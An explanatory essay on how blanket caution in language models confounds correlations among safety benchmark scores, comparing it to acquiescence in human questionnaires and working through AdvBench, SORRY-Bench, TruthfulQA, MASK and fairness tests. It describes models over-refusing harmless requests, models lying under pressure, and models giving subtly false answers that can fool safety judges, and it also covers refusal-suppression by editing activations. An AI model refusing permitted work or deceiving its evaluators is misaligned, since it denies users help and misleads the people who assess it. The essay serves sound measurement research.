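# Blanket caution as a confound in correlations among AI safety scores

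## The question and its precedent in human questionnaires

Blanket caution is a language model's general readiness to refuse, hedge or abstain, which depends little on whether the request calls for it. It makes AI safety harder to measure because many safety tests reward these behaviours. Models that score well on one safety test often score well on others, and some researchers take this as evidence of a common underlying safety. The same pattern would appear if some models declined more of everything and each test measured that one habit. Psychologists faced a similar problem with questionnaires in the first half of the twentieth century, when they noticed that some people agree with statements mostly regardless of their content. Much of what they learned also applies to models.

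Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. One model refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 3 of the harmless ones. Another refuses 97 of the harmful requests and 60 of the harmless ones, including questions about household chemicals, medication and locks. If the tester uses only the harmful requests, the models score 95 and 97, and the second looks slightly safer. The tester can't tell from these scores that the second model also refuses most harmless requests.

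In this literature, a refusal is any reply in which the model declines a request. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful one. For example, a programmer asks how to kill a process and the model refuses because of the word "kill". Hedging means answering with so many qualifications that the model commits to no claim. Abstention means declining to answer or act because information is missing or the model is unsure. Refusal, hedging and abstention can all be correct. A model behaves well when it abstains because it does not know the answer, or when it refuses to help with a poisoning. Caution is "blanket" when the model shows one of these behaviours at about the same rate whether or not there is a reason for it.

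The evidence for a common safety trait consists mostly of correlations across models. Each model is a data point with a score on each of two tests, and the correlation is high when models that score well on one test also tend to score well on the other. Caution alone could produce such a correlation. Suppose a model's score is S₁ = D₁ + C on a test of harmful requests and S₂ = D₂ + C on a test of honesty, where D₁ and D₂ are the specific dispositions the tests are meant to measure and C is the model's blanket caution. If D₁, D₂ and C are unrelated across models, the covariance of the two scores equals the variance of C. If caution makes up 40% of the variance of each score, the correlation is 0.4, even though the two dispositions are unrelated.

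Only differences between models matter in this calculation. If every model were equally over-cautious, C would be a constant and would add nothing to any correlation, even if it were large.

### A scale on which agreement always counted

Psychologists use the term "response style" for a habit of answering questionnaire items in a certain way regardless of their content. The best-studied one is acquiescence, which is agreeing with statements whatever they say. Jordan (1977), in *The Use of Covariance Structure Analysis for the Exploration of Acquiescence*, traces its discovery to a true-false knowledge test that Fritz gave in 1927. The test was very hard and had equal numbers of true and false statements, yet the students' wrong answers were more often "true" than "false". Lentz proposed the name acquiescence in 1938.

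Jordan points out that a surplus of "true" answers does not by itself establish a response style. Everybody might lean slightly towards "true". For a style to exist, some people must consistently lean that way more than others, so that a score for the lean (for example, the number of "true" answers minus the number of "false" ones) is reliable from one half of the test to the other. C must meet the same condition for the models.

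The problem became famous with the California F-scale (F for fascist), a questionnaire that Theodor Adorno and his colleagues published in 1950 in *The Authoritarian Personality*. They theorized that an authoritarian personality combined about nine traits, including conventionalism, submission to authority, superstition and a preoccupation with power, and they wrote statements for each. In the final scale, agreeing with a statement always raised the authoritarian score, so a person who agreed with everything out of habit scored as strongly authoritarian.

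Adorno and his colleagues knew of the danger. According to Jordan, they had written items on which disagreement counted as authoritarian, but those items correlated poorly with the total score and were dropped when the researchers revised the scale. To see why this would happen, let t be a person's authoritarianism and a the person's acquiescence, and assume that the two are unrelated. An item scored for agreement measures t + a, while an item scored for disagreement measures t − a. If most items are scored for agreement, the total also behaves like t + a. Acquiescence then raises the agreeing items' correlation with the total and lowers that of the disagreeing items. An analyst who keeps the items that correlate best with the total will discard the only ones that could have exposed the problem, and the scale's internal consistency will rise as a result. Anyone who assembled a battery of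 safety tests by keeping those that correlate best with the average score would run the same risk.

The remedy was to write reversals, items that state the opposite of the originals, and give both versions to the same people. Someone who holds a view should accept the original and reject its reversal. When Douglas Jackson tried this with the F-scale, he expected a negative correlation between agreement with the two versions and found a positive one. In 1958, Christie and colleagues had difficulty finding undergraduates who would wholeheartedly endorse the original statements and firmly reject the reversals. Those who embraced the originals gave an "enthusiastically random pattern of response to the reversed items", in a phrase Jordan quotes.

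Chapman and Bock estimated the size of the effect by reanalysing nine studies that had used reversals. Jordan reports that acquiescence accounted for 18 to 39% of the reliable variance of the original F-scale and authoritarian content for 36 to 52%. The remainder came from the covariance between the two, since the variance of t + a is the variance of t plus the variance of a plus twice their covariance. Because the covariance belongs to neither source alone, the analysts could not divide the score cleanly into a part due to belief and a part due to habit, even with good reversals. Jordan calls the acquiescence components among the largest in any published scale.

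### The dispute over response styles

Researchers argued for years over whether the F-scale was typical. Lee Cronbach had supplied the vocabulary in 1946, when he defined a response set as a tendency that leads a person to answer differently than he would if the same content came in a different form. Samuel Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets* reserves the word "style" for tendencies that last over time and show up across different tests and even outside testing. Cronbach allowed that response sets might reflect deeper personality traits, but he regarded them mainly as an "enemy to validity". Couch and Keniston went further in 1960. They treated the habit of agreeing as a stable trait and divided people into yeasayers and naysayers. In their results, the yeasayers tended to be extroverted, expressive and impulsive.

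The boldest claims concerned the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, or MMPI, a questionnaire of true-false items that clinicians use to assess psychological disorders. Researchers had applied factor analysis to its scales, a method that infers unobserved variables, called factors, from the correlations among scores. A scale's loading on a factor measures how strongly its score depends on that factor. Jackson and Messick (1960), in *Acquiescence and the Factorial Interpretation of the MMPI*, gathered all the available analyses and compared each scale's loading on the largest factor with the proportion of its items on which the answer "true" raised the score. The loadings and proportions were closely correlated, with four of the correlations above 0.85. Jackson and Messick took this to suggest that acquiescence was a major source of variance on the MMPI.

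A correlation of that kind doesn't settle whether a factor reflects real complaints or a tendency to agree. If the scales that measure one sort of complaint happen to consist mostly of items scored "true", either kind of factor will follow the scoring direction equally closely. Block (1965), in *The challenge of response sets*, examined this confusion of meaning, acquiescence and social desirability (the tendency to give answers that look good) in the MMPI, and argued that the response-style researchers had exaggerated the influence of style. One of Leonard Rorer's objections in "The great response style myth", published the same year, was that different measures of acquiescence often correlate very little with one another. *Acquiescent Response Tendency* (2005) singles out this objection as the main point that critics of balanced scales seize on.

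Rorer's objection applies to language models. A habit that appears on one questionnaire but not on the next cannot explain why scores on the two correlate. Likewise, blanket caution can explain correlations among safety tests only if a model's readiness to decline on one test carries over to the others, which has to be demonstrated.

Defenders of response styles had two replies. Damarin and Messick, in *Response Styles as Personality Variables*, reviewed the factor-analytic evidence and concluded that more than one basic disposition lies behind the measures of any single style. If so, low correlations between measures of acquiescence are to be expected, because they measure different things. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, distinguished a tendency to agree with items one doesn't know how to answer from a tendency to accept many different characteristics as self-descriptions.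 Jordan tested this distinction by giving 199 undergraduates items that varied in both scoring direction and the use of negation. The first tendency appeared strongly, and the second hardly appeared. The students fell into two groups that differed widely in verbal ability. The agreement component was about twice as large in the group with lower verbal ability, while the content and error components were similar in size in both groups.

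The other reply concerns the burden of proof. *Acquiescent Response Tendency* cites a series of studies in which acquiescence had correlates of its own, and argues that any finding from a scale worded in one direction therefore has at least two interpretations. A researcher who chooses not to balance the scale is asking readers to accept the preferred interpretation on faith. This argument holds even if Rorer was right about most questionnaires, because a response style confined to a single scale can still distort what that scale appears to predict. It does not show that the distortion is large in any given case.

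The evidence for a large effect remained uneven. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, an article in *Psychological Bulletin*, concluded that bias towards agreement was a major factor on authoritarianism scales but not on the MMPI. It argued that the results differed because authoritarianism scales depend heavily on how the items relate to a theoretical syndrome, use ambiguous items, and score every item in the same direction. The article also held, as Messick did, that people fall back on agreement when they are uncertain, so someone who knows every answer on a vocabulary test has no reason to do it.

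Later survey research treated acquiescence bias as real but modest. According to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), Jon Krosnick's 1999 review of the field put the effect at around 10%, and Rammstedt and Farmer (2013) are among those who have found it in personality questionnaires. Krosnick's figure can't be compared with the 18 to 39% from the F-scale to show that the effect shrank, because the older range is a share of the reliable variance in a single instrument that was unusually prone to the bias. Rammstedt and Farmer examined how acquiescence affects the structure that analysts find in personality scores, which is the closer parallel to the question about models.

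### Whether language models acquiesce

Language models learn from text that people wrote and reproduce several human biases, so they might also agree too readily. Tjuatja and colleagues tested for this in 2024, along with four other biases known from survey design. The models' answers changed when the wording changed, but in no consistent direction.

Braun found three weaknesses in that test. Its part on acquiescence rested on only 176 questions, and it was confined to English. The rewording was also a poor one. To turn a choice between two options into a yes/no question, Tjuatja and colleagues had added phrases such as "wouldn't you say", and a "yes" or "no" to a negative question of this kind is ambiguous even between people. (The models, Llama 2 and GPT-3 among them, were also of an earlier generation.)

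Braun's study used 7,595 questions from nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. All the tasks used legal texts, though some, such as judging whether a sentence defines a term, weren't legal questions in themselves. Each question came in five versions. The neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. The others asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, whether it didn't agree that it was valid, and whether it disagreed that it was valid. Every version told the model to reply with a single word. An acquiescent model should choose the first option more often when that means saying "yes" or agreeing than it does in the neutral version. In the last version, a model has to answer "no" to agree that the clause is valid, which separates a preference for a particular word from a preference for agreeing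 with the claim.

Braun tested five models, the largest being Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o. None showed the human pattern in English. The plain yes/no version produced 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to the second option than the neutral version, depending on the model. The question with "don't you agree" produced a smaller shift in the same direction. In German and Polish, the wording also changed the answers significantly, but no pattern held across models. Braun concluded that the models have a bias towards the word "no" in English, whether that word expresses agreement or disagreement.

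The counts are good evidence for the first half of that result, that the models do not acquiesce as people do. The second half is less certain. The table shows how many of each model's 3,394 English answers amounted to choosing the first option. In the last column, these are the "no" answers.

| Model | Neutral choice | Plain yes/no | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 2,279 | 1,390 |
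| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 1,416 | 734 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 2,557 | 1,605 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 1,289 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,417 | 1,476 |

If the models simply favoured the word "no", the last column should exceed the first. It is lower for all five, and all five answered "yes" more often than "no" when asked whether they disagreed. Braun finds a rise in "no" by comparing these answers with how often a model picked the second option in the neutral version, but "no" here means the first option. For GPT-4o, that comparison gives a 17% increase, whereas comparing "no" with the first option gives a fall of about 31%. The counts fit better with a lean away from the category that the question names, whichever word expresses it.

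The neutral version may also have been biased. Braun always listed the category that later became "yes" first, and Llama-3.1-8B, asked in the neutral form about liability clauses, answered "Cap" for 1,241 of 1,246 clauses. Its accuracy on that task rose from 50% to 80% with the plain yes/no question. Some of the apparent shift towards "no" therefore probably comes from losing a preference for the first option. Braun also acknowledges testing only one prompt for each version and using texts from a single domain. All five models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

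The study offers more of a warning than an estimate about blanket caution. Human response styles do not transfer to models by default, so the existence of human yeasayers is not evidence that models have a similar habit. The models also had little chance to be cautious, since the instructions required a one-word answer. Of 152,788 replies to the yes/no versions, only 369 did not begin with "yes" or "no".

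### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

The two kinds of test are most alike in how they are scored. A test made only of harmful requests rewards refusal on every item, just as the F-scale rewarded agreement on every item, so a high score on either can come from the trait being measured or from a habit of refusing or agreeing. Uncertainty probably plays a similar role in both. A cautious model and a less cautious one would probably differ mainly on requests whose harmfulness is in doubt, since both will refuse a plain request for a nerve agent.

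Two human response habits resemble blanket caution more closely than acquiescence does. *Response Sets* describes reliable differences in people's willingness to guess, from those who answer only when certain to those who attempt every item, and a tendency to choose the middle category, possibly from an unwillingness to commit. The first corresponds rather well to abstention and the second to hedging. On ability tests, though, caution lowers scores, because people who guess often usually know something and gain from guessing. Penalties for wrong answers reduce guessing on average, but bold students still guess more than timid ones, so the difference between people continues to affect their scores. On a safety test with only harmful requests, caution raises scores instead.

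The analogy is imperfect because developers train models to refuse certain requests, while nobody sets out to teach survey respondents to agree. Training that makes a model better at recognising harm may also make it readier to refuse in general. If so, disposition and caution will rise together, and the covariance term that Chapman and Bock could not assign to either source will be large for models too.

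Refusing is also often the right answer, and may be the conduct the test is meant to check. Acquiescence is by definition independent of content, and no questionnaire item calls for it. When a person ticks "agree", the tick is only a sign of the attitude being studied, whereas a model that declines to explain how to make a poison has already done the safe thing, whatever led it to do so. Some defenders of the F-scale similarly argued that a readiness to agree with statements might be part of the submissiveness the scale was supposed to measure, much as one might count caution as part of safety and not as measurement error. Peabody replied in 1966, in a passage Jordan quotes, that it matters in theory and in practice whether high scorers are "confused and apathetic or fanatical true believers".

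Reversed items are also harder to create for AI safety tests than for human questionnaires. A psychologist can reverse the wording of a statement while still asking about the same belief, so a consistent person must change their answer. A harmful request cannot be reversed this way. To make refusal the wrong response, the tester has to change what is being requested. A test with both harmful and harmless items (a two-sided test) therefore compares a model's behaviour on different requests, not on two wordings of the same request. A model may refuse a harmless item because it refuses readily or because it has mistaken the item for a harmful one, and the refusal alone does not show which.

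## Checking which safety scores rise when a model refuses, hedges or abstains

The F-scale's flaw was visible in its scoring key, where agreement raised the score on every item. An auditor can check the scoring rules of AI safety tests in the same way, by working out what a model would score if it gave one reply to everything, such as "I can't help with that" or "I have no comment". Such a model doesn't recognise harm or show knowledge of any fact. If it would do well on a test, a real model can improve its score there through caution alone.

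If a model with an average score of s per item starts to refuse a share q of the items, regardless of their content, its expected score becomes (1 − q)s + qv, where v is the constant refuser's average score. The change is q(v − s), so blanket caution raises the score when v is above s and lowers it when v is below. Where the constant refuser scores 100%, low-scoring models can gain the most, and a model that already scores 99% can gain at most one percentage point.

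Most tests of harmlessness send a model harmful requests and record how often it declines. AdvBench (2023) is a set of such requests. *HarmBench* (2024) supplies another, along with a standard way to compare automated attacks on models. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm. Researchers usually measure robustness by the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that get a model to produce what it should not, so a low rate is good. Tests of honesty include *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions, and *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,500 scenarios that give models a reason to lie.

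| Score | What the constant refuser gets | Effect of more blanket caution |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, share of harmful requests declined | 100% | Raises it |
| Attack success rate (lower is better) | 0% | Improves it |
| TruthfulQA, share of answers that are true | 100% | Raises it |
| TruthfulQA, share both true and informative | Credit only for unanswerable questions | Lowers it for most models |
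| MASK, honesty score | 100% | Raises it |
| MASK, share of explicitly honest answers | 0% | Lowers it |
| Factual test, share correct | 0% | Lowers it |
| Factual test with points off for errors | 0 points | Raises it for models that are often wrong, lowers it for the rest |
| Fairness test on which a refusal counts as unbiased | No measured bias | Improves it |
| Over-refusal test, share of harmless requests answered | 0% | Lowers it |

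The entries assume that whoever or whatever judges the replies recognises a refusal when it sees one.

Collections of safety tests tend to reward refusal more often than they penalize it. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave eight benchmarks to as many as 192 models and coded each response as 1 if the benchmark rewards it. They list five of the eight as tests of refusing harm, where a 1 generally meant a refusal, and only one, OR-Bench-Hard, as a test of over-refusal, where a 1 meant answering a harmless request. In an unweighted average of the eight, a model that always refuses would score about 62.5% from those five tests alone.

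### Harmful requests and attacks

The harmlessness tests give the same result for a model that always refuses, but not for every cautious reply. On AdvBench, testers count a reply as a refusal, and the attack as a failure, if it contains any phrase from a set list. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) describes this rule, which goes back to a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. Xie and colleagues instead check whether the reply contains substantial content that helps with the unsafe instruction. If it does, they count the request as fulfilled, even if the reply also contains apologies or warnings. They count every other reply as a refusal, even one that sounds willing.

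A hedging model can pass under one rule and fail under the other. If it writes "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this" and then gives full instructions, it passes AdvBench's phrase search but fails on SORRY-Bench. A habit of apologising can therefore raise a model's AdvBench score even if it declines nothing. If the model instead promises to help but produces nothing useful, it fails the phrase search, because the reply contains no listed phrase, but passes on SORRY-Bench, so a model too weak to write usable instructions gets the same credit there as one that refuses.

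*HarmBench* describes the AdvBench approach as mainly refusal detection and replaces it with a classifier trained on judgements from GPT-4. *What Counts as Attack Success?* surveys 76 studies of attacks on models. Of these, 23 reused an earlier paper's definition of harmfulness, 18 used an existing model as the judge and 12 used ratings of harm, with some combining several methods. Attack success rates from different papers may therefore measure different things, but they still depend on how cautious the model is, because a bare refusal contains nothing harmful and any competent judge will record it as a failed attack.

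A model can have a low attack success rate on a robustness test for either of two reasons. Many attacks disguise a harmful request or add a string of odd characters to it. One model may resist because it still recognises the request, while another may decline anything that looks strange, including a harmless question with the same characters attached. A tester who sends only harmful requests will get the same rate from both.

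A cautious model can also gain points by refusing requests that not everyone considers harmful. SORRY-Bench includes legal advice among its 44 categories. Xie and colleagues found that most models give such advice and that only Gemini-1.5-flash consistently refused it. Each category has ten instructions, so refusing legal advice can add up to 2.3 percentage points to the total score. Xie and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest that users exclude the categories they consider permissible.

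The constant refuser need not stay imaginary. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, built something close to one as a control for a safety method of their own. Their method attaches small modules, trained on harmful answers, to a language model called Mistral-7B. A further component, the router, learns from 800 safe answers how to combine the modules so that the replies are safe and still informative. For the control, they trained the modules on a fixed refusal message instead and kept the router's training data the same. The control refused almost everything. A GPT-4o judge then rated the replies of each system for safety in four categories of harm:

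| Category | Mistral-7B unmodified | Full method, four modules | Refusal-only control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 9.2% | 79.8% | 100% |
| Drugs and weapons | 18.1% | 73.5% | 100% |
| Economic crime | 16.5% | 86.9% | 100% |
| Psychological harm | 20.5% | 93.7% | 98.1% |

The control beat the method it was meant to test in every category. It is more surprising that the control passed at all, because Hashemzadeh and colleagues describe their safety check as requiring useful, factual or relevant information as well as the absence of harm. Bare refusals should fail the information requirement, yet the judge passed nearly all of them. Reading the rule alone would have led an auditor to expect the opposite result, so auditors should also run a constant refusal through the actual judge.

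Their second score, for informativeness, only partly corrects the problem. The judge rated each safe reply from 1 to 10, and the control averaged between 5.0 and 5.4, about the same as unmodified Mistral-7B, which ranged from 4.8 to 6.0 in these categories. The full method reached 7.2 to 7.8. The control also scored far above a Mistral-7B that they trained directly on the 800 safe answers, which stayed below 2. So a model that tries to answer and does so badly can score lower on informativeness than one that never tries. Hashemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their safety score cannot detect over-refusal by itself, since polite refusals count as safe, and they measure over-refusal separately.

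*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some models appear to comply with harmful requests but give subtly false answers. This lowers their honesty, but it raises their harmlessness score if the judge notices that the answers are useless and lowers it if the judge is fooled.

### Truthful answers that give no information

Lin and colleagues wrote the TruthfulQA questions to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. They count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement, so, as they point out, a model that answers "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful. Their human judges gave "I have no comment" a truth score of 1.0, the same as a correct fact.

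TruthfulQA scores answers for informativeness as well as truth, because a model can get a high truth score by declining to answer. "I have no comment" scores 0.1 for informativeness on a question that has an answer. It scores 1.0 on a question that has none, such as who won the 2032 presidential election, so a model isn't penalized for abstaining when it has good reason to. On each score, an answer passes if it reaches 0.5.

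Hedging raises the truth score much less than abstaining does. For example, when asked how much of the brain people use, a model replies that it isn't sure of the exact percentage but thinks it is around 10%. This reply scores 0.2 for truth under the judges' scheme, so it fails. The hedge would help only if the model withdrew the claim altogether. A hedged answer that is probably right scores 0.8, slightly less than a flat "no comment".

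Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3-era models, which are long out of date, but their results show how far the two scoring methods can diverge.

| Model and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, default prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3 175B, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| UnifiedQA 60M | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% |
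| GPT-J 6B | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% |

The first two rows show the same model under different instructions. The "helpful" prompt instructed the model to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. True answers rose by 37.7 percentage points, but answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3.2. The other 34.5 points came from true but uninformative answers. UnifiedQA 60M, a tiny model built for question answering, scored almost the same on truth as this best version of GPT-3, but came last of all 19 combinations of model and prompt on answers that were both true and informative.

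The choice of score also changes how truthfulness relates to model size. Lin and colleagues' main finding was that larger models were generally less truthful. GPT-J 6B is about fifty times the size of GPT-Neo 125M, which belongs to the same family. Its share of true answers was 16.8 points lower, but its combined score was 7.9 points higher. The finding holds for falsehoods, because the larger model asserted more of them, but the smaller model's lead came from answers that carried no information. A researcher who correlated TruthfulQA with model size, or with any other score, could get a positive or a negative correlation depending on which TruthfulQA score they used.

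Many later users of TruthfulQA have no human judges. Some use automatic similarity measures, which compare a model's answer with a list of true and false reference answers and pass it if it is closer to a true one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use one such measure, BLEURT-20. A non-answer's score then depends on whether it resembles anything on the list. Lin and colleagues describe taking true answers from Wikipedia or another source and adding variations, but they don't mention non-answers.

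Their own figures suggest that BLEURT still passes non-answers. Under the "helpful" prompt, 36.7% of GPT-3's answers were uninformative, and the human judges counted all of them as true. An earlier version of BLEURT agreed with the judges on 94.1% of all the answers, so even if every disagreement was over an uninformative answer, it passed at least five in six of those. Given the prompt, most of the uninformative answers were presumably the phrase "I have no comment". BLEURT may fail more evasions that are worded differently, since half of UnifiedQA 60M's answers were uninformative and BLEURT matched the human verdicts on only 58% of that model's answers.

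TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice form, but the check doesn't apply to it because the model writes nothing. Testers compute the probability the model assigns to each reference answer, and the score is the share of the total probability that falls on the true ones. A tendency to abstain can't show up in the score unless the reference answers include a non-answer.

### Lies, evasions and wrong answers

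A model can also be truthful on TruthfulQA because it knows more. Ren and colleagues designed MASK to separate honesty from knowledge. They first give the model a reason to misstate a fact, for example by asking it to draft a press statement for an organisation that would prefer the fact to be different. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. A second language model identifies the claim in each reply. If the claim made under pressure contradicts the belief, the reply counts as a lie.

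MASK's honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies. Evasive replies don't count as lies, so a model that always refused would score 100%. Replies on subjects where the model showed no consistent belief don't count as lies either. The judging model also treats phrases such as "some people say" as making no claim, so MASK rewards hedging as well as refusal. TruthfulQA gives full marks for truth to a model that withholds a claim, but not to one that hedges it.

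Ren and colleagues also publish the share of replies that were explicitly honest, so readers can calculate from the two figures what share were neither honest nor lies.

| Model | Honesty score | Explicitly honest | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 86.9% | 13.9% | 73.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 47.6% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.5% | 27.1% | 29.4% |
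| Grok 2 | 37.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the highest honesty score of the 32 models in the full results but the lowest share of explicitly honest replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has by far the largest share of honest replies but ranks eighth on the honesty score. The 405B Llama model scores 15.5 points higher on honesty than the 70B version, even though a smaller share of its replies were honest. It lied less because far more of its replies made no clear claim or concerned matters on which it had no clear belief.

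The last column mixes caution with ignorance. Llama 3.2 1B answered only 23% of the neutral questions accurately, so in many cases it probably had no belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computation were less honest, with a rank correlation of −0.60. When they excluded the cases in which a model had no belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative. With a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts, the correlation disappeared. Some of the apparent honesty of small models therefore came from ignorance, and the rest of the column still includes every evasion.

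Under the formula for blanket refusal, refusing half of the pressure prompts at random would have raised Grok 2's honesty score from 37.0% to 68.5%, just above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 66.6%. Grok 2 would still have lied at the same rate on the prompts it answered.

There is nevertheless a good case for counting only lies against a model. Ren and colleagues set out to measure lies of commission (false assertions), not what a model withholds. One of their six kinds of prompt asks for misinformation outright, and a model that declines to write it has behaved well. The share of explicitly honest replies gives no credit for declining, so a model that always refused would score 0%. Both scores therefore depend partly on how cautious a model is. If testers report the shares of lies, honest replies, and refusals or evasions, readers can see how much of a score comes from refusals and evasions, though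 not which of them were appropriate.

If a test of factual knowledge counts only correct answers, as Ren and colleagues' accuracy measure does, a model that always refuses scores zero. A model that abstains when it would otherwise have to guess scores no better than one that makes up an answer, and scores worse whenever the made-up answer happens to be correct.

Testers can change this by deducting points for errors, as designers of human ability tests have long done to discourage guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and an error loses p points, a model that answers everything and is right on a share a of the questions averages a − p(1 − a) points per question. A model that always refuses scores 0. Refusing at random therefore raises a model's expected score if a is below p/(1 + p), which is one half when an error loses one point and three quarters when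 it loses three. Because random refusal helps weak models and hurts strong ones, whether such a score rewards or punishes blanket caution depends on which models the researcher has collected. Abstaining only on questions it would get wrong helps any model, but this requires predicting its own errors, so it is not blanket caution.

### Fairness scores that count refusals

Many fairness tests ask a model to choose between groups of people and look for a pattern in the choices, so a model that declines to choose shows no pattern. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests wrongly count refusals as fairness. They cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 refused 98% of the questions on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, which leaves very few answers to judge it by.

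To see what the refusals concealed, the researchers wrote 4,800 questions by combining 30 descriptions of people, 16 social categories and ten phrasings. Each question lists ten groups, such as ten nationalities, and asks which is most likely to fit a description such as "a strong job candidate". The descriptions are divided equally into favourable, unfavourable and neutral. The researchers asked ten open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families these questions, first normally and then with the models' tendency to refuse reduced.

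The reduction changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Himelstein and colleagues subtracted the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. The difference is a direction associated with refusing. When they removed the component along this direction, or shifted the activations away from it, the models answered questions they had previously declined. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one of the repeated attempts produced a valid choice of a single group.

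| Model | Normal | Refusal reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.63% | 100% |
| Llama-2-13B | 17.81% | 99.31% |
| Gemma-7B | 48.73% | 98.92% |
| Qwen-7B | 27.46% | 98.96% |
| Qwen-14B | 12.85% | 94.33% |

Once they answered, all ten models favoured some groups over others to a statistically significant degree. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, chose liberals as the likely students of a prestigious university 46% of the time, which is 360% more often than the 10% that an even split among ten groups would give.

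Refusals can hide such a preference. One common measure is the gap between the shares of the groups chosen most and least often. Suppose a model answers only 12.85% of the questions, and the gap among those answers is 0.40. If the tester computes each group's share over all questions, including refusals, the gap shrinks to about 0.05. A model that always refuses never chooses any group, so its gap is zero and it looks perfectly fair. Himelstein and colleagues avoid this by measuring the distribution of choices among valid answers.

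It is less clear whether the preferences Himelstein and colleagues found are unfair. The questions have no right answer, and declining to say which nationality is most likely to produce a fraudster seems better than choosing one at random. An even split is also a debatable standard, and they grant that other baselines are possible. With so many responses, a significance test can detect quite small departures from an even split.

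The intervention may also have created the preferences instead of uncovering them. To check this, Himelstein and colleagues ran BBQ with and without it on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the bias scores were largely stable. But the refusal rate on the ambiguous questions fell only from 73% to 69%, so the intervention had changed little that could have affected the scores. Their test on Llama-2-7B is more persuasive. They gave the model its questions together with various answers, without the intervention, and its activations already separated the answers it would later favour from the others. This makes it more likely that the preferences existed before the intervention, at least in this model.

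A test of visible behaviour may reasonably count a refusal as unbiased, because the user has not received a biased answer. The score becomes misleading when someone takes it as evidence that a model has no preferences, or correlates it with a harmlessness score and concludes that fair models are also harmless. Both scores would improve if the model refused more often.

### From scoring rules to correlations

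Once the sign of caution's effect on each score is known, one can predict how the scores will correlate. Take two tests that both reward refusal, and standardise the scores so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models. Let each score depend on its own disposition D, on the model's blanket caution C and on noise E:

S₁ = 0.5D₁ + 0.7C + E₁

S₂ = 0.5D₂ + 0.7C + E₂

The dispositions and caution also have a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.26. Each score has a loading of 0.5 on its disposition and 0.7 on caution, so its variance is 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.26 = 1. Caution accounts for 49% of that variance and the disposition for 25%. These values are only illustrative, because the check on the constant refuser gives the sign of a loading but not its size.

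If D₁, D₂, C and the noise terms are all unrelated, the correlation between the scores is the product of the two caution loadings, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

If the second test instead rewards answering, as a test of harmless requests does, caution lowers its score. Its loading is then −0.7, and the correlation becomes 0.7 × (−0.7) = −0.49. Two tests that both reward answering correlate at (−0.7) × (−0.7) = 0.49 again. If caution doesn't affect one of the two scores, it adds nothing to their correlation. Scores on tests that reward refusal should therefore correlate positively with one another and negatively with scores on tests that reward answering.

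If blanket caution explains the correlations, models that score higher on tests of refusing harmful requests should score lower on tests of answering harmless ones. A general safety or competence that helped models recognise both kinds of request would instead make these scores correlate positively. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a negative relation between OR-Bench-Hard and both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, as caution predicts. Tests that all reward refusal cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict positive correlations among them. At least one score must reward answering, much as the F-scale needed items on which disagreement counted towards the score.

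Three scores allow a slightly sharper test. If caution is all they share, the product of their three correlations equals the product of their squared loadings on caution, which can't be negative. So either all three correlations are positive or exactly two are negative. Any clearly different pattern means that something besides caution connects the scores.

In practice, the dispositions will probably be related too. If ρ is the correlation between D₁ and D₂, and caution is still unrelated to both, the correlation between the scores is 0.25ρ + 0.49 when both tests reward refusal and 0.25ρ − 0.49 when one rewards answering. Even if the two tests measure the same disposition (ρ = 1), the second correlation is −0.24. A researcher who saw that result might conclude that the tests measure conflicting dispositions, when they differ only in how they score a refusal.

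Training can also make caution correlate with the dispositions. Suppose each disposition correlates with caution at 0.3 while the two remain uncorrelated with each other. The covariance of two scores that reward refusal then rises from 0.49 to 0.70 and the variance of each from 1 to 1.21, so their correlation rises from 0.49 to 0.58. The additional 0.09 can't be attributed to caution alone or to the dispositions alone. Chapman and Bock met the same difficulty when they tried to divide up the variance in F-scale scores.

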